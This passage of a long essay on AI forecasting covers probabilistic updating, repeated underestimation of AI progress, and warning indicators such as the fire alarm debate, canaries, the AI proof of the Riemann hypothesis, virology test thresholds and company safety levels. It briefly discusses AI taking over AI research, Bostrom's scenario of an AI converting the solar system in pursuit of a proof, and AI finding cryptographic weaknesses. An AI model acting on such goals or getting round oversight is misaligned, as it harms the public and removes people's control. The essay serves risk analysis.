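| Mathematics: 94% on FrontierMath | two scores | December 2026 | about 2030 (Todd), later for most of LEAP | September 2026 |
| Mathematics: a Millennium problem | none for AI | – | 2030s (LEAP) to 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The comparison is biased in favor of the trends. The FrontierMath line uses a score from the end of 2025, which the experts did not have when they made their forecasts. People who already knew the results also reconstructed the protein and image lines.

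Even so, AI arrived earlier than the trend implied in every row that gives a trend date, except the one for Yamashita's forecast about Go. Extending a trend would have made most of these surprises smaller, often by years, but AlphaFold 2 would still have surprised a forecaster who relied entirely on the trend, as would AlphaGo if the forecaster had extrapolated from the wrong years.

Three of the seven results had no usable trend line to extend. Nobody had a series of scores for drawing from captions or for solving famous open problems, and scores on MATH were almost flat until they rose sharply. Alexander's five prompts later filled the first gap with little effort, but only after the first surprise had happened.

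## Should repeated surprise change the next forecast?

Extending trends takes data, and some of the biggest surprises had no usable trend. A cruder remedy that needs no such data is to move every forecast earlier if AI capabilities keep arriving sooner than expected. Probability theory supports a weaker rule than this, though it can seem to justify the shift because anyone who expects to revise a forecast upwards could do so today.

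### What a forecaster can know about the next revision

Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis H some probability and will soon learn whether an event E has happened. Then

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability the forecaster will give H after learning that E happened. Today's probability is therefore the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised this rule as conservation of expected evidence.

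Paul Christiano's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad is a good example. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and wrote that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. For 25% to be the right average, a failure had to lower it to x, where

0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × x = 25

which makes x 23.7%. He could therefore be 92% sure that his next revision would be downwards, but only by 1.3 points, against a small chance of a rise of 15.

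Forecasters can often predict the direction of their next revision. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains why they should not therefore "just go ahead and update now", as LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* advises. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, that person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Today's estimate should therefore be 42%. It will probably rise by 8 points but may fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

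The rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. If today's probability is p, the chance of it later reaching k times p can't be more than 1 ÷ k, because otherwise the average later forecast would be above p. A forecast of 5% should therefore reach 50% at most one time in ten. The market on P versus NP made that move within about a week.

Some revisions that look extreme pass this test easily. The Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis moved from 2059 to 2035 in a year. If the 2059 date meant a 50% chance within 34 years, with the same chance each year, it implied about an 18% chance by 2035. A coherent forecaster could have up to a 36% chance of later raising that 18% to 50%.

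Carlsmith made a forecast in 2021 that failed his own test. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the dangerous kind of system by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. He realised that if he were looking at one, he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warranted, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. The same check works for capability forecasts. A mathematician who would abandon a forecast if AI proved a certain theorem should ask how likely that proof is, and whether today's forecast allows for it.

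### Do four misses count as four?

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four AI results that all happened. Whether this proves bias depends on how closely the results were connected. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see all four happen about once in 32,000 cases. If a single cause settled them all, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one.

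The truth is probably in between. Suppose the superforecasters saw a 10% chance that language models would improve very fast, and that in that case the four results had probabilities of 75%, 60%, 90% and 20%. If the results had small probabilities otherwise, these numbers reproduce the superforecasters' forecasts.

| How the results are connected | Chance of all four | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 32,000 | 15 bits |
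| All depend on a 10% chance of fast improvement | 1 in 120 | 7 bits |
| One cause settles everything | 1 in 43 | 5 bits |

In the middle row, the results are five times as likely if the chance of fast improvement was 50% rather than 10%. That is decent evidence that the superforecasters underestimated this chance. Treating the four surprises as independent would raise the ratio to 625 to one, but most of that apparent evidence would come from counting the same mistake four times.

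Successive surprises are better evidence because forecasters can learn from each before making the next forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Jacob Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores again in the second year, and says that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress". This claim is too strong, because the second miss on MATH was small, Steinhardt's own forecast for it was slightly too high, and the AI 2025 survey found no consistent bias on benchmarks.

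A forecaster who learns sensibly can still miss in the same direction several times in a row. For example, a forecaster might think a slow and a fast rate of progress equally likely, with each year's data twice as likely under the true rate. If the fast rate is true, the forecaster's confidence in it rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. Forecasts that average the two rates, weighted by that confidence, will be too low every year, by a half, a third, a fifth and then a ninth of the gap between them. If the slow rate were true, the forecasts would be too high every year. We see only one of these histories, so the errors look more foolish than they were. According to a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have discussed a similar pattern in market forecasts of interest rates.

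Todd faced a similar choice between two rates in early 2025, and that one doubt affected several of his forecasts at once.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a more formal test. If uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p) for a probability p, a coherent forecaster's squared changes in probability should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. In Carlsmith's example both come to 0.0256. When the P versus NP market jumped from 5% to 50%, the squared change was 0.20, but uncertainty went up. The jump looks like overreaction, but a proper test would need many questions with a full history of revisions, because the equality holds only on average. Even failing that test wouldn't show that people are stupid. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that political beliefs often drift predictably, and doubts that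 irrationality is the main reason.

### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Forecasters have blamed their surprise on straight-line thinking, and Todd's record gives that explanation some support. After he stopped treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain, he predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026. Most people expected about three hours, which models had reached by spring. But he also forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may prove too high. Straight-line thinking can't explain Mohammed AlQuraishi's surprise at AlphaFold 2, because he had expected progress to slow once the easier part was done.

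People may also be surprised repeatedly because they judge a technology by its current faults. Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models were suited to forecasting. A year later, de Neufville noted that the models now understood that probabilities add up to 100% and could count the r's in "strawberry". But current faults are a fair guide to the near future. Image generators eventually drew Scott Alexander's five scenes, but forecasters who gave them a 90% chance of passing the test in 2023 were wrong.

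Base rates, meaning how often something has happened before, have a better forecasting record than their critics admit. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change. But base rates fail when the process that produced them is replaced. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, which was a reasonable guide to what they would do next but a poor guide to what 10,000 copies of a model would do in 88 hours.

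The evidence for overlooked investment is more solid because it includes numbers people wrote down in advance. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with assumptions Ajeya Cotra had made for a model of AI timelines. Cotra had assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, far less than OpenAI had already spent on GPT-4. Participants' reasons for low figures included cost-cutting at big companies and a data shortage that would favour smaller models. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* has since settled its first yearly figure at $178 million, five times the superforecasters' forecast but well below Cotra's.

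Forecasters therefore did underestimate investment, which would have lowered their forecasts for many benchmarks at once. But this doesn't explain all of the surprise, because much of Minerva's gain on MATH came from better data and prompting, which cost far less than a larger model.

Specialists also know how hard their problem has been for people, and this can mislead them. Daniel Litt said he had assumed that models would do mathematics roughly as people do. METR finds that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so human completion time is still a useful guide, but relying on it too heavily can cause errors in either direction. Driving is easy for most adults, which may have made driverless cars seem closer than they were.

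Except for the spending forecasts, most of this evidence consists of people explaining their own errors after they knew the result. Hindsight bias affects such explanations too, and several causes could explain the same error. Todd's later forecasts are a better test, though there are only a few.

### Should every date move earlier?

There is a serious case for changing the next forecast after repeated surprise. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public have all underestimated what AI can do on tasks that a program can check, and some groups did so again after earlier misses. Investment is still growing. In November 2026, even some of the most aggressive forecasters found that they had underestimated the pace of progress.

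In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November, so the result carried at least 4.6 bits of surprisal. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner give up all its human researchers than do without it. Before the update, the most optimistic member of the team had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

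But the same team's record also shows that a fixed correction is risky. In February it judged that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the pace of its AI 2027 scenario, which suggested moving dates later. By November it estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures measure different things, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, anyone who had kept applying the February correction would have been adjusting in the wrong direction.

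Past errors don't show how large a correction should be, either. Dividing the actual wait by the expected wait gives the factor by which each forecaster should have multiplied their estimate.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: a Millennium problem | 29 years | under 2 years | 0.06 |
| Coulom, 2014: Go | 10 years | under 2 years | under 0.2 |
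| Hypermind, 2021: 50% on MATH | nearly 4 years | 9 months | 0.2 |
| AlQuraishi, 2018: 85 on the protein contest | 4 years | 2 years | 0.5 |
| Hsu, 2007: Go | 10 years | 8 years | 0.8 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Musk, 2015: full autonomy | 2 years | over 10 years | over 5 |

Applying these ratios to a new ten-year forecast gives anything from seven months to more than fifty years. Much of that spread is normal. If a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving every year and a forecaster gives the correct median, the ratio will fall between 0.15 and 3.3 in 80% of cases, so a ratio of 0.2 is consistent with a good forecast. The table also includes famous cases, which people remember because the misses were large.

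Levermore's less selective test of the 2016 survey supports the same conclusion. Moving every date closer by a factor of 1.5 made the forecasts less accurate, at least up to early 2023.

Adjusting a forecast for past surprises can also correct the same error twice. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress than experts did on METR's time horizon. Someone who still applies the 2022 correction to superforecasters' forecasts may be adjusting for a mistake the superforecasters have already fixed.

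*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Shifting the forecast by a standard amount after every impressive release would worsen the overreaction to weak evidence and might still be too little when the evidence is strong.

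The correction should also depend on the subject. Open Philanthropy found errors in both directions in Metaculus users' forecasts, so moving every forecast forward would have reduced some errors and enlarged others. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves, while most of its political and cultural predictions did not. There are no settled forecasts to correct for the arrival of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

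A modest shift toward faster progress is justified when a group has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress on a particular kind of task and hasn't yet changed its method. Pre-2026 forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematical results often fit this description. Forecasts about driverless cars, jobs or elections do not, and surprises in mathematics don't justify shifting them.

### Wider ranges, several trends and frequent scoring

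Forecasters could have softened many of the surprises by widening their ranges, even without knowing the direction of the next error. Cotra's forecast from January 2026 shows how much wider the ranges might need to be. Planned Obsolescence gives a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this implies about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours, which became Cotra's own guess within two months. Raising that chance to 10% with the same median would have required a range of roughly 9 to 61 hours instead of 15 to 40.

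A range that wide is less useful for planning, and half of the extra width covers a slowdown for which there was little evidence. Reaching only nine hours would have meant less than one doubling in a year, when the horizon had recently been doubling almost twice a year.

Forecasters can widen their range where they are unsure by giving weight to several trends. Todd could have treated the old and new rates as separate possibilities instead of averaging them, assigned each a probability, and updated those probabilities as scores came in. That would have given more probability to the outcome that happened and made it clearer which new results should change his mind.

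Lifland and his co-authors now use several methods. Their original model depended on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. By November the team had half a dozen ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

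| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. They rely heavily on METR's estimate and on information from Anthropic, and a flaw in either source could shift several dates together, much as one underestimated driver produced several misses in 2022. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the roughly sixteen months between the first date and the last.

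Scoring forecasts frequently is slower to help, but it can show whether a correction is needed at all. If medians are unbiased, outcomes should exceed them about half the time. By luck alone, at least four out of five outcomes will exceed them 19% of the time, and at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. Forecasters therefore need at least ten results that don't all depend on the same thing, which is more than most individuals have for AI. They can build such a record fastest by using questions with deadlines a few months away. These questions should cover revenue, adoption and physical tasks as well as benchmarks, because ten benchmark scores from the same generation of models may provide little more evidence than one.

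## Can expert surprise or named milestones warn of dangerous capabilities?

Forecasters who widen their ranges and regularly score their forecasts will still sometimes be surprised. Another kind of protection is a warning indicator, an observation that people agree in advance to treat as a signal that a more dangerous capability is near. It doesn't require anyone to guess a date, but it only helps if someone sees the signal in time and acts on it.

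Expert surprise is a poor indicator because it depends as much on what people expected as on what AI did, so it fades as they get used to rapid progress. Aaronson reports that his nine-year-old son, on hearing of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, said he wasn't even surprised at this point. Surprise also doesn't measure how dangerous a result is.

### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people will never get an agreed signal that artificial general intelligence is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored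 the smoke. If three students had each decided independently, at least one would have reacted in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Yudkowsky thinks each student was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

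He expected AI to give only ambiguous warning signs. Even inventors often fail to see their own success coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less. People can also dismiss an impressive result, sometimes correctly, because the first impressive tasks that AI manages tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

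At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that programs, which then scored between 50 and 60% on Winograd schemas, would not reach 80 or 90%. Winograd schemas test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".

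A few months later, a new method reached about 70%. Both predictions seem to have held until their deadlines, though programs reached about 90% on the schemas during 2019. Yudkowsky objected to the silence because he thought that anyone who could rule out general AI for decades should have a list of lesser feats they could rule out for two years.

One reader's comment weakens the historical examples. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Wright's "fifty years" may therefore have been a reasonable estimate, as may many of the expert forecasts that AI has overtaken. But such forecasts still don't work as warnings, because they are the same whether the event is near or far.

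Katja Grace, whose survey of AI researchers Yudkowsky had cited, replied in 2021 that fire alarms don't work mainly by making fear respectable. People often ignore alarms, and they often leave burning buildings without hearing one. Alarms also provide information and interrupt what people are doing. Grace argued that groups can overcome inertia in other ways, such as when evidence accumulates or someone speaks up, so the lack of a single decisive signal matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

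The nine years since 2017 partly support both of them. Nobody has found a sign that everyone accepts, but governments have set up AI safety institutes and companies have written safety rules without one. Yudkowsky had imagined, as an illustration, a sudden flood of papers solving frightening problems while experts kept disagreeing about what it meant. OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 fits that description well. He also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep mocking the worry, but company leaders now give some of the shortest timelines.

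### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was more hopeful in 2020. He proposed watching for milestones he called "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. They included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and AI that passes limited versions of the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person. He thought people would have ample time to build safeguards after AI reached one of these milestones.

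*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, points out that if the canaries collapse only shortly before human-level AI, and much more capable systems follow soon after, anyone who waits for the canaries will act too late.

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgment. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for finding them, which they had first published as *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). It has three steps:

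1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to some important event, such as AI that can do every task better than people.
2. Have them draw a map showing which milestones depend on which.
3. Pick as canaries the milestones that many others depend on.

Suppose experts list ten abilities and think that six of them require a good long-term memory, while only one requires better speech recognition. A breakthrough in memory would then be a warning that several other abilities may follow quickly. Cremer and Whittlestone cite the training of networks with many layers as a precedent, since it led to unexpectedly fast progress on images, speech and translation. Their method also requires experts to explain more than a survey of dates does, because a map shows why people disagree and what would change their minds.

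However, the map's accuracy depends on whether the experts are right about which abilities depend on which others. Daniel Litt lost his bet partly because he had assumed that models would need the same skills as human mathematicians. If he and like-minded colleagues had drawn a map in 2025, it would have included skills that models turned out not to need, and people watching for those skills would have missed the warning.

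Some candidate canaries are also hard to observe. Those for human-level AI included flexible memory and "symbol-like representations", in which a system stores ideas as separate units it can recombine. Language models may have acquired both to some degree, but nobody can say when.

### Milestones that AI has passed

| Milestone | Who named it as a sign | Status | What people had agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
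| World champion beaten at chess | various people | 1997 | nothing |
| Champion beaten at Go | various people | 2016 | nothing |
| Self-driving cars | Etzioni, 2020 | driverless taxis in several American cities | build safeguards |
| AI doctors | Etzioni, 2020 | good at some narrow tasks | build safeguards |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Christiano, 2022 | July 2025 | raise his estimate for transformative AI |
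| Matching a team of virologists on a test | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2025 | by April 2025 | raise their estimate of the risk of an epidemic |
| Riemann hypothesis | Andrew Sutherland, mathematician, 2024 | November 2026 | nothing |

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, adds the Turing test and making art to the milestones that AI has passed. According to the explainer, few people took these milestones as a sign that general AI was imminent because there was never wide agreement on what any of them would mean. Two readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether Go had been such a sign. One had it on a personal list of things to expect before the end, while the other had heard only that Go would take AI ten more years.

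The last column shows the main weakness of these milestones. Paul Christiano and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had written down roughly how much a result would change their estimates but tied no action to it. Etzioni had an action in mind but set no score for his canaries, so people can argue indefinitely about whether a taxi that drives only in certain cities counts.

His list also missed some dangers. AI reached expert level on the virology test before anyone could reasonably say that AI doctors had arrived.

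### Was the Riemann hypothesis a warning?

When Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it in advance for three decades. Mowshowitz quotes the statement in full. Yudkowsky argued that AI might earlier have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation doesn't apply to a problem people had chosen beforehand.

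There are fewer such warnings on record than "three decades" suggests. Häggström found a clear one from 2024, when Andrew Sutherland of MIT described an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis as "not one I'd want to meet". Williams mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. But that story is about the danger of giving a powerful system a badly chosen goal, and it doesn't imply that a system able to find the proof must be dangerous. Häggström had also remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as an example, but when he checked, it was about P versus NP.

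Yudkowsky compared the proof to a company's announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the product isn't immediately deadly, but the same process might soon get there. He thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything that someone can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Häggström agrees that skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research, and fears that AI could begin to improve itself within months. A few days before the proof, Aaronson had told his wife that many of the smartest people he knows expect this in 12 to 18 months. (She still wanted to fix a leak in the house.)

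In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) found the result amazing but denied that it meant general AI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work, and the proof relied on Lean and its library mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's win at chess, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. Williams similarly thinks AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

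*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) uses a different comparison, AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that Deep Blue mostly showed that chess was easier than people thought, while AlphaGo showed that fairly general techniques could go further than expected. Claude is more like AlphaGo in this respect, and it is far more general than either game-playing program. For example, it also writes much of Anthropic's code.

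Someone might still object that the hypothesis was simply easier than people thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted this but replied that much more efficient AI methods may then also be easier to find than expected.

How strongly the proof suggests that dangerous AI is near depends on how much more likely the proof was if that is true than if it is false. Suppose someone had given a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI would be able to take over AI research within two years. If the proof was four times as likely if that is true as if it is false, the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. If it was only 1.5 times as likely, the probability rises to 27%. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree mainly about this ratio, and neither has given a figure for it.

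A program can check the results of several dangerous tasks, such as whether an attack on a computer system works or whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. The proof is a much better warning for these tasks than for biological weapons, where checking requires slow laboratory work. The objection that skill at checkable problems may not carry over is strongest for tasks such as negotiation, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

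### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify the link between milestones and danger in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

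| | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Models gain abilities such as matching the team | 1.5% |
| The same, with stricter model safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If these risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% with the new abilities. The increase of 1.2 percentage points in annual risk adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

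Most participants thought that models would not match the team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the non-profit that helped create the test, to compare a model with such a team. They found that OpenAI's o3 had probably reached that level by April 2025, only a few months after the experts made their forecasts. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that AI also outperformed 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities. If the experts saw an even chance of a model matching the team within five years, they were giving it less than a 5% chance of doing so within four months, or more than 4.4 bits of surprisal.

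This mistake matters more than a wrong guess about an Olympiad medal because the experts' own risk estimate depended on it. If 0.3% was their overall forecast, it had to be an average of the risks with and without the new abilities. The abilities could then have had at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% already makes 0.3%. Once models had an ability that the experts had treated as unlikely, their own answers implied a risk closer to 1.5%. (Medians from different questions needn't fit together exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

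The test may not measure the danger. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that risk has been low partly because only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes. It predicts that if hundreds of millions could get the same skills from a chatbot, the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude. The experts' estimate rose only fivefold. Their figure seems more plausible, because someone who can answer questions about an experiment may not be able to carry it out, and very few people want to start an epidemic.

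In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that the chance would double if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful. In the earlier study, good answers on a written test had been enough for forecasters to multiply their estimate of the risk by five. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but the written test now looks like a less reliable sign of danger than it did.

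### Choosing a threshold

A written test takes few resources and gives an early warning, while a laboratory trial takes months but measures the danger more directly. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 models would actually help an amateur make a weapon.

| | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 9 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 20% |
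| Laboratory trial | 7 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 70% |

Raising the pass mark on the written test would reduce the false alarms but miss more dangerous models. Which error is worse depends on the response. If p is the chance that an alarm is correct, a precaution that costs C and would prevent harm H is worth taking when

p × H > C

At 20%, that means the harm prevented must be more than five times the cost. Extra filters on a chatbot may well meet that threshold, while halting all development might not. The written test could therefore trigger the filters immediately, along with a laboratory trial to decide whether stronger measures are needed.

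An early signal is useful only if it leaves enough time:

usable warning = time from signal to danger − delay before people learn of the signal − time needed to respond

If a milestone comes two years before the danger, people hear of it after six months, and safeguards take a year to build, that leaves six months to spare. If people start deciding what to do only after hearing the news, they may use up those six months arguing, so the response needs to be ready beforehand. As one reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, people react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so even a somewhat arbitrary signal might work if people trained for it.

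AI companies' safety frameworks come closest to using named milestones as warnings of dangerous capabilities. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explains how Anthropic's framework matched thresholds for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with numbered safety levels. A model that reached the third threshold was placed at the third level, which required stricter security and safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied that level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. This approach accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

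So people did act on a warning in this case, unlike with chess, Go or the Riemann hypothesis. But a company that writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and pays for the safeguards has a reason to interpret unclear results favourably, and it can rewrite the thresholds. In his essay, Yudkowsky objects more generally that an institution that has ignored several clear signs probably won't respond well to the next one, which he calls the law of continued failure. A threshold agreed in advance doesn't remove this problem, but it makes the failure easier to see.

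### When the strongest models are not public

Delays in learning of a signal matter increasingly because AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased version of Claude. According to Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz cites, the work was finished on 16 November, four days before the announcement. Claude had given such a proof a 0.05% chance within 40 days. It later identified its biggest mistake as not considering that the proof might already exist and that the question itself was a hint.

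Delays can be much longer than four days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 207 days, as METR first estimated, and a company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, the internal model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. Outsiders who test only public models would then detect that a threshold had been crossed six months late. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That was a defensible reading of the results published by then, and the Riemann proof followed three months later.

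The same essay mentions two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, that Anthropic had published in July. They showed that AI could do original work in the field. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

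In this case the warning came after the capability. The July results could have been an earlier warning, but nobody seems to have agreed on what to do if AI began to find weaknesses in codes. The companies did tell the American government before they told the public. On 2 December, as The Record reported, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move.

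There may still be time to prevent harm, because an attacker would first have to rediscover the weaknesses. Outsiders can't easily judge how long that would take, but two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third could probably do so too. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and new standards can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.
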